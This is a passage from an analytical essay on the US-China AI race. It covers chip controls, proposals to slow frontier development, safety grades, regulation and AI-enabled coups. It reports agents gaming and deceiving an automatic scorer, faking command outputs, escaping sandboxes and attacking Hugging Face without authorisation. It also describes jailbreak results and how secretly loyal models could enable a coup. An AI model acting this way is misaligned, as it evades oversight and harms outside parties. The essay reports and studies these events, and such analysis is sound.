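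Training methods spread too. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) that when one country finds a better method, the other soon learns or steals it. Even a company that published and sold nothing would help its rivals a little if they heard what its model could do, because they would know that the same thing was worth attempting. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The remark shows that news of the model reached China, but not that any Chinese lab changed its plans.

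The essay *America First* takes the argument that slowing American labs would also slow their imitators and applies it to open-weight models. It adds that American companies could keep their lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing to make progress internally. The essay calls this speculation, and nobody has good measurements of how much each route contributes.

### Why chips may matter more than models

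A new American model helps both countries, while chip controls mainly hold back China. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Anthropic cites an analysis of the companies' product roadmaps that forecasts Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecasts leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. That advantage is smaller than the Huawei comparison suggests, presumably because Chinese companies use many chips that Huawei didn't make.

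A forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, shows how much the lead depends on the controls. Alexander reports its estimates of how much compute each country would add in 2026. He also gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute provides a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold advantage adds the same amount, the forecasts imply the following leads.

| China's access to American chips | American compute added per unit of Chinese compute | Implied lead |
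|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 | 18 to 36 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 | 12 to 24 months |
| Direct sales of advanced chips as well | About 2 | 4 to 7 months |

This is a rough guide, because a lead depends on all the chips a country has, not only those added in one year. The worst case has not happened, since Beijing has kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

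With smuggling included, the table implies a lead of at least a year, longer than the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measure. Anthropic attributes the difference to distillation and weak controls, which it says let Chinese labs stay closer than their own chips would allow. It hopes to reach the 12 to 24 months of its good scenario by fixing both problems. Alternatively, compute may matter less than Alexander's rule assumes. Tighter controls would help settle the question, because they should widen the gap if Anthropic is right.

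The United States could still tighten its chip controls considerably. American law covers the sale of chips but not remote use of them, and Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic's essay appeared in May. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The government bureau that polices such smuggling had about $50 million a year for its work on chips, according to Alexander.

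### Do controls speed up China's own chipmaking?

The usual objection to chip controls is that they push China to replace American chips sooner. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. A government that sees itself falling far behind may also spend more on catching up. Some critics add that Chinese researchers with fewer chips learn to use them more efficiently.

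Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to make its own chips, and had launched its Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip investment fund years before the controls began. China still has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and who dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. The executive presumably wants to buy the chips, so this testimony isn't neutral either.

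Alexander thinks China would take American chips and develop its own at the same time. Beijing's refusal of most H200s is further evidence that selling chips to China doesn't end its drive for independence. But years of American controls may be one reason Beijing is so determined not to rely on American suppliers, so the objection could still be partly right about how that drive began.

He is more dismissive of the idea that scarcity makes researchers cleverer. He argues that researchers in both countries are already looking for efficient methods as hard as they can, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. He also argues that if a shortage of chips were good for a country, America should want safety rules strict enough to leave its own companies with fewer chips. He finds that people who defend the idea won't accept this conclusion.

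Whether controls help America keep its lead depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. Alexander says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. If AI becomes decisive within three years, controls would widen the lead when it matters, and a stronger Chinese chip industry would come too late. If AI takes 15 years, controls might have sped up that industry and left America with a smaller lead than it would have had without them.

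A large lead in compute is also vulnerable to war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. American companies depend on Taiwan's factories for their best chips, so a conflict there could destroy much of the advantage that the controls protect.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

A lasting lead would still do little for safety if American companies always developed AI as fast as they could. Until this year, Amodei saw little point in slowing down. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on giant AI experiments, he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he explains what changed his mind. AI has been advancing much faster since around the summer, mainly because it helps build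 its successors, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computers without being told to showed what might go wrong. Today's models are also capable enough for researchers to learn from.

His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would continue to train new models throughout, but take enough time to make each one safe.

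According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead.

This condition leaves less time than Amodei wants. He hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities, but the measured lead is seven or eight months. American companies could gain the remaining time only if tighter chip controls lengthened the lead, if slowing down also slowed their Chinese imitators, or if China agreed to slow down too. So the plan relies heavily on chip controls. Anthropic thinks they could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is almost exactly the extra time Amodei wants.

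Spending the whole lead on caution would also be unwise, because it would leave the two countries level, and Aschenbrenner considers a tight race the most dangerous kind. The size of the lead is also uncertain. It has been as short as four months by Epoch AI's figures, so a government that planned to spend seven months might discover too late that it had fallen behind.

Chinese commentators noticed a tension in the plan. According to Stan, the technology policy observer Xiang Ligang thinks Amodei accepts that China's cooperation will eventually be needed, yet is trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Amodei could answer that a lead gives China a reason to negotiate, but China has less reason to agree to a slowdown that would keep it behind.

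Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry called the proposals "fearmongering". Singer doubts that this position is permanent and thinks it may change as Chinese companies see more dangerous behaviour in their own models. Later, in November, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps towards a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow either country down, but it suggests that some cooperation is possible while they compete.

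American companies also have to slow down together. Leicht explains that they would need to agree on what pace is safe and find a way to check that everyone kept to it. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might make this difficult. If even one major developer refused, he says, the risk would be almost as great as before.

The national lead is a poor guide to whether a company will slow down. Anthropic can't use America's lead to slow down without losing its own lead to OpenAI, which is right behind it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

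### How much lead has anyone spent?

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants for the whole industry.

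Researchers have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The last column compares each delay with a seven-month lead, assuming China continues at full speed.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | About 1% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | About 17% |
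| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | About 59% |

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay, but even a delay several times longer would use up very little of the lead. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again with each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that this effect is still limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

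The two waiting-period estimates also assume that companies follow the rule for as long as AI is accelerating. Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait only as an experiment, and other companies are free to ignore it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. The comparison is fair if the danger is close and large. If it is neither, a small delay that lets a company practise slowing down might be a sensible start, and Lifland gives Anthropic some credit for that.

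In one earlier case of a company holding back an important model, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. Bessent called the model a breakthrough in the AI race with China (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public model in the same class as Mythos Preview.

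Anthropic used about two months of its lead to let partners repair their software, but it delayed only the public release of a capability and kept developing new ones. That kind of restraint helps much more with misuse than with loss of control, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that it can be hard to tell when it had a choice.

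Anthropic's proposals for other companies deserve more suspicion than the limits it accepts for itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. An industry-wide slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. A delay that applies only to Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity because it gives rivals a chance to catch up, but Anthropic risks very little with a delay this short.

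### Would safety rules lose the race?

Alexander argues that the safety laws under debate in late 2025 would add far too little to AI companies' costs to end America's lead. California's act and similar proposals mostly require disclosure, testing and protection for whistleblowers. He estimated that the testing might cost a company $25 million, while training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that extra staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the next round of rules.

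At that price, a country able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large. By Alexander's rule of thumb, that would shorten its lead by three to six days.

He admits that his estimate could be ten times too low and that there might be ten such rules. If each of ten rules added 10% to the cost of training, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about fourfold. America would lose five to ten months of its lead, enough to matter in a close race. But nobody was proposing rules on that scale when he wrote.

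Safety rules might lengthen the lead. California's act makes developers describe how they protect their models from theft, and security that better prevents AI from escaping also keeps out Chinese spies. Safety advocates want chips to report their location, which would make smuggling harder. Alexander worries more about laws that burden schools, hospitals and small businesses whenever they use AI, since China hopes to win by deploying slightly weaker models faster.

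His argument does not cover Amodei's newer proposal, because a 60-day wait causes delay directly. The estimated delay is 126 days, 20 to 40 times the three to six days that Alexander's safety rules would add. Anyone defending the wait has to show that the extra time is worthwhile.

Leavy argues the opposite, that slowing down helps China. He sees two ways to win: owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Alibaba's Qwen was downloaded three billion times in six months, and developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese AI. Outside inspectors, tests before release and a power to withdraw dangerous models suit a model that its company controls, but not an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and alter.

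The point about open weights is a good reason to write the rules carefully. But China took the lead in open-weight models before any American slowdown, while the leading American companies were choosing to keep their best models closed. Slowing those companies down would not obviously change that.

The point about superintelligence depends on how much America slows down. A delay of two or three days would give China almost nothing. A 60-day wait would cut a seven-month lead to about three months if China continued at full speed, which is a serious loss. The loss would be smaller if Chinese labs depend on copying American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin goes further and calls it "complete BS" to believe that China would carry on and win if America slowed down. Beijing's response in September gives little support for his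 confidence.

Selling advanced chips to China would probably help it more than the 60-day wait would. On the figures in the compute table, the sales would shorten America's lead by 8 to 17 months, compared with about four for the wait. Alexander notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", strongly opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the chip controls. A government worried mainly about China could refuse to sell the chips, accept the wait, and still expect a longer lead than if it sold the chips and skipped the wait.

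## Whether governments or companies determine how safely AI is built

The accident argument for an American lead assumes that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. Evidence about individual companies can test this assumption and show whether developers differ more within each country than between the two countries.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers from both countries by the same standards. The institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, collected evidence on nine companies up to early June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas on the American school scale, where a C is worth 2 points and an F is worth 0. The overall score is the average of the six areas. The last columns here show two of those areas. "Current harms" covers results on safety tests and harm that has already happened, and "existential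 safety" covers plans and research for controlling much more capable systems.

| Developer | Country | Overall | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
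| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, counting Google DeepMind as American because it belongs to an American company, though its headquarters are in London. That difference of about 1 point is half the difference between Anthropic and xAI, and xAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies.

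Country accounts for about 43% of the variance among these eight companies, and nearly all the rest is among the American ones. A random split of the eight into groups of five and three would account for about 14% on average, so country does seem to matter. But the figure depends heavily on which companies are included, and leaving out xAI alone would raise it to 74%.

Grades can also change quickly while the government stays the same. In the six months after the previous edition, Meta rose from a D to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, but by the summer Z.ai still had no published safety framework. Strict laws don't guarantee a careful company. The institute considers the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation, yet Mistral, a French company, finished last.

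### How the grades favour companies that publish

The institute relies mostly on public documents, and admits that it often can't tell a company that does little safety work from one that says little about it. Ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Four of the five American developers answered it, as did Z.ai, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Answering can't raise a company's score much by itself, since Z.ai scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba.

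National habits probably matter more. American companies often publish their own safety commitments, while Chinese companies tend to follow official standards, sometimes before they are final. A company's own commitments give outsiders more to grade. The institute says it isn't obvious which kind of commitment companies are more likely to keep. It gave the experts a summary of Chinese rules to help them judge fairly.

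The gap between American and Chinese grades is smaller where outsiders can test models for themselves, as would be expected if differences in what companies publish explain much of it. For current harms, which the experts judged partly on public benchmarks, the American grades average about 1.5 points and the Chinese grades about 1.4. For risk assessment, which depends heavily on what companies disclose about their own testing, the averages are 1.8 and 0.

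Other explanations are possible. Chinese developers may really do less testing. Some American companies also lost marks for current harms because of lawsuits over suicides or failures to protect children, and similar harm in China might be harder for outsiders to discover.

In existential safety, the area most relevant to losing control of AI, the grades didn't split by country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D or a D+, and everyone else failed, including the American companies Meta and xAI. The experts found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and owed their better grades mainly to their research and support for outside researchers.

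Those three companies and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now say whether they pause would depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. These changes also make a good grade this year weak evidence of how a company will behave in a closer race.

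### Tests of Chinese models

Anthropic bases its claim that Chinese developers are less careful largely on three findings:

- CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training, on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.
- As of last year, none of 13 top Chinese labs had disclosed tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and only 3 had published any safety evaluation results at all.
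- An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

Anthropic and CAISI both have a stake in these results, but the two models have open weights, so anyone can repeat the tests. Small choices about how to run the tests are also unlikely to fully explain a difference as large as 94% to 8%.

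The tests are good evidence about misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack would probably have got help more easily from R1-0528 than from the American models. The finding about published evaluations is weaker evidence, because a lab can test a model without publishing the results.

R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and later evidence is more mixed. The institute's experts said Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than expected and that it was more open than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Alibaba and Z.ai got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI. DeepSeek did worse than Alibaba and Z.ai, so a test of one Chinese developer is only weak evidence about the others.

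The three findings provide little evidence about loss of control. A model is still doing what its user wants when it helps a criminal write malware, and it could still pursue something nobody asked for even if it refused every malicious request. One of the institute's experts said that in some of the worst harms so far, including cyberattacks, alignment is arguably "working 'too well'", because models flatter people or obey malicious ones.

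The tests could still be indirect evidence of a developer's other safety work, since a developer that hasn't trained its model to refuse dangerous requests may have neglected that work too. But companies have commercial and legal reasons to prevent embarrassing answers, and those reasons don't necessarily lead them to study whether an agent would deceive its developer.

### What open weights do to safeguards

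A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block suspicious users and fix weaknesses as it finds them. It loses these powers when it publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the company can't recall the copies.

This limits what better refusal training could achieve in China. If DeepSeek had cut its rate from 94% to 8%, R1-0528 would have been harder for a careless user to misuse, but a skilled attacker could still have removed the safeguards. The decision to publish the weights may therefore matter more than how well the model refuses.

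Open weights have mixed effects on the risk of losing control of AI. Outside researchers can examine an open model closely and may find dangerous tendencies that its developer missed. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, no company or government can switch off every copy.

More Chinese than American companies release their best models openly, but Chinese law doesn't force them to. Anthropic thinks that Chinese labs are moving towards keeping their best models closed. If that continues, one of the clearest differences between the countries could shrink without any change in safety law.

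### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's control happened at an American company. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym in separate, isolated computer environments. They set up a message board without permission and used it to help each other cheat.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

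Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. Many then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate to avoid detection by the automatic scorer. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

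In more than 7% of the transcripts available to the investigators, agents had faked the output of their own commands. The fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators found that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

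Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so training them to refuse malicious requests would not have been enough. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

The incident also shows how little the safety grades can predict. The institute published its index in the same month as the attack, and its experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and outside testing. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Testing before public release would therefore not have caught the problem. The institute had identified this weakness in its index, noting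 that OpenAI's outside testing ended only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Managers may also have had a chance to prevent it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, a few people at one company made the most important decisions, and executives elsewhere could have decided differently under the same laws.

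Other companies have had milder incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The institute's experts noted that an agent at Alibaba had acted without permission, and credited the company with handling the incident properly.

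These reports don't show that American agents misbehave more often than Chinese ones. American companies have far more computing power to run agents, and their agents are generally more capable, so the agents have more opportunities to cause trouble. The companies may also report more of it. A fair comparison would mean giving American and Chinese agents the same long tasks in the same environment and counting how often they broke the rules.

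### Embedded evaluators

The Hugging Face investigation was unusually open but narrow in scope. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and did not pay them. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after July 13. The investigation did not cover either of these.

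Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Such evaluators might have learned about the message boards in May rather than August. They could also check claims that the safety index's experts have to take on trust. Those experts found almost no company with a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers.

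Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. No law required this, and Anthropic already had the highest grade. Careless developers most need such evaluators but are the least likely to accept them voluntarily, because they have more to hide. Amodei therefore wants governments to make other frontier companies work with them too. The results would still depend heavily on who chose the evaluators.

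### American rules

California's SB 53 is binding law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It covers loss of control, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and causing mass casualties or enormous damage.

Its duty to report incidents is narrower. A developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It also has to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this substantially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody and seldom tried to deceive people, so it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack.

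The act has probably changed how some companies behave. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But some already had voluntary frameworks, and the new versions sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a project. xAI got an F despite having a framework. A new Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring independent audits.

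The federal government has mostly preferred voluntary agreements. In August it agreed with the leading companies on a framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether anyone is following it.

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of protection:

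1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, in training as well as in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is short, but it does address loss of control. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is close to the definition of alignment. The companies also promised to work to stop their models from hacking systems "in unintended ways", a response to incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

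But the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. So far it is hard to identify anything a company has done only because of the Accord. Anthropic, for example, had committed to embedded evaluators earlier the same month.

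The US government can act much faster when it chooses to. In June, within days of Claude Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These orders relied on export controls rather than safety law, and they limited who could use the models without limiting what the models did inside the companies. Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack.

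### Chinese rules

China has more binding rules for AI services than the United States, and heavier penalties. Companies there must register their algorithms, pass security assessments before they launch a service, keep records of where training data came from, label AI-generated content and make sure their models refuse certain requests. Authorities can fine them up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspend their services, remove their apps from stores or revoke their licences. Serious cases can lead to prison.

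Even voluntary standards can be hard to avoid. One of them, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to carry out the security assessment that the binding rules require. A company faces no penalty just for ignoring it, but regulators use it to judge whether the company has met its legal duties.

These rules affect what companies do, because a developer can't legally launch a public service without meeting them. The institute's experts thought the grades for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own safety efforts. The rules have less effect on copies of a model that people run elsewhere. A company can satisfy a regulator partly by putting filters on its own app, but people who download the model don't have to use those filters. This may be one reason a developer in a country with strict rules on refusals could publish a model that complied with 94%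 of malicious requests.

The larger gap is in what the rules cover. According to the institute, no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or sets out how companies should assess them. The main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services for the public, so they would not cover a research prototype like the one at OpenAI as long as the company used it only internally.

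China may fill this gap. A draft from Shanghai offers early guidance on frontier risks, and the national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 signals that the government intends to write standards for them. Neither is binding yet, but Chinese companies often follow official guidance early to stay on good terms with regulators.

Chinese law is stronger on registration and content, while California's act is stronger on loss of control. Neither requires a developer to show, before training a model, that it can control it. A Chinese or American company that built a dangerous system in secret and never offered it to the public would face few legal obstacles beforehand.

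### How much of the difference follows the flag?

The gap between American and Chinese developers in the safety index is largely due to three American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, while Meta and xAI average 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese developers. Comparing the Chinese developers with only Meta and xAI, instead of all five American companies, shrinks the gap by about three quarters.

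Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have the strongest models. These companies may be safer because they are richer and can afford larger safety teams, or because building more capable models forces them to take the dangers seriously. If so, a Chinese company that took the lead might become more like them. But their practices may instead be better because of who founded and joined them, and then a Chinese company in the lead would not necessarily do the same. No Chinese company has yet led the field, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

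The data also cannot show whether Beijing makes its companies similar in safety. The Chinese scores lie within 0.41 points of each other, while the American scores span 2.01 points. Uniform government requirements could produce that pattern, but so could chance, since the data cover only three Chinese companies, all near the bottom of the scale.

If state control determines how safely AI is built, a developer's nationality could come to matter more than it does today. With one decision, the Chinese government might make every major Chinese developer test for loss of control. Under voluntary agreements in the United States, Anthropic could invite evaluators in while xAI did nothing. Congress could narrow that difference by making the measures in the Accord compulsory.

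The case against Chinese developers is fairly strong for misuse, especially against DeepSeek and Moonshot, and open weights make it stronger. It is much weaker for accidents. The evidence suggests that the best American companies do more safety work than any Chinese company in the index, but it does not suggest the same of the average American company. One of the best American companies also had the most serious known incident. Someone who wants an American lead to prevent accidents should therefore care which American company leads and whether outsiders can see how that company works.

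## Whether democratic institutions would restrain those who control powerful AI

Even if developers learn to control powerful AI completely, somebody still has to decide what it does. A president, general or chief executive can be unaccountable even in a democracy, so the argument for a democratic lead depends on institutions that could stop such a person.

Democracies rely on several checks on their leaders. Voters can remove a leader, courts can rule that an order is illegal, and legislatures can refuse funding or investigate. Journalists can expose what officials try to hide. Officials, police and soldiers can refuse to carry out orders.

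The other checks depend heavily on that last one. A court has no army, so a ruling matters only if officials obey it. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump pressed Georgia's secretary of state to "find" enough votes to win the state, and the official refused. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law.

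People refuse orders under authoritarian governments too. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison and other units carried out the order, but a ruler always has to wonder how many people will refuse.

AI that could replace soldiers and officials would end that worry for any government, including America's. The United States would still have elections and courts, but a president could ignore them with much less risk.

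### How a small group could take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy, for three reasons:

1. Political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
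2. People running an AI project could give its systems secret loyalties, so that the systems pass every test and later help their makers take power.
3. A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design.

Heads of state and generals are best placed to use the first of these, because they already command the forces they would automate. Secret loyalties suit company leaders better. A secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, and some of those could eventually control military equipment. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest didn't intervene.

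*How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, covers three forms a takeover might take. Plotters could turn the existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

A private army seems the least likely way to seize power soon, because other people would probably notice the factories needed to equip it. An AI-enabled military coup would not be possible until armed forces let AI run much of their equipment. An elected leader would need the least new technology, since leaders in many countries have weakened courts and legislatures without any AI. Weakening them would be easier if AI could replace every official who resigned in protest.

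Competition between developers offers some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level, so neither has sole access to the strongest AI. But relying on competition conflicts with the safety argument for a large lead, because a developer far ahead of everyone else would have the most time for caution as well as the best opportunity to seize power.

Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for both companies and governments:

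- Developers should train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and let several independent groups test whether it does.
- Auditors should search models, training data and code for secret loyalties.
- Security should stop even senior executives from using a version without safeguards.
- Developers should share their most capable systems with several institutions, so that no small group has them alone.
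- Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and nobody should direct enough of it to stage a coup.
- Legislatures and government agencies should hire people who understand the technology well enough to oversee it.

Most of these rules are sensible even if a coup is unlikely, but they restrict the same people who would have to adopt them. For example, a president who wants obedient AI won't ask for AI that can refuse orders. The best time to agree on the rules is therefore before anyone has the technology, while leaders still have to fear what their successors or rivals might do with it.

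### What happened when a company refused the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested several American checks at once. Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models, but its contracts prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered the department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from a later court opinion.

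The sanctions included an order from President Trump for federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, as MeriTalk reports. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label the government can apply to suppliers it thinks might expose it to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for it, and ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

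The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

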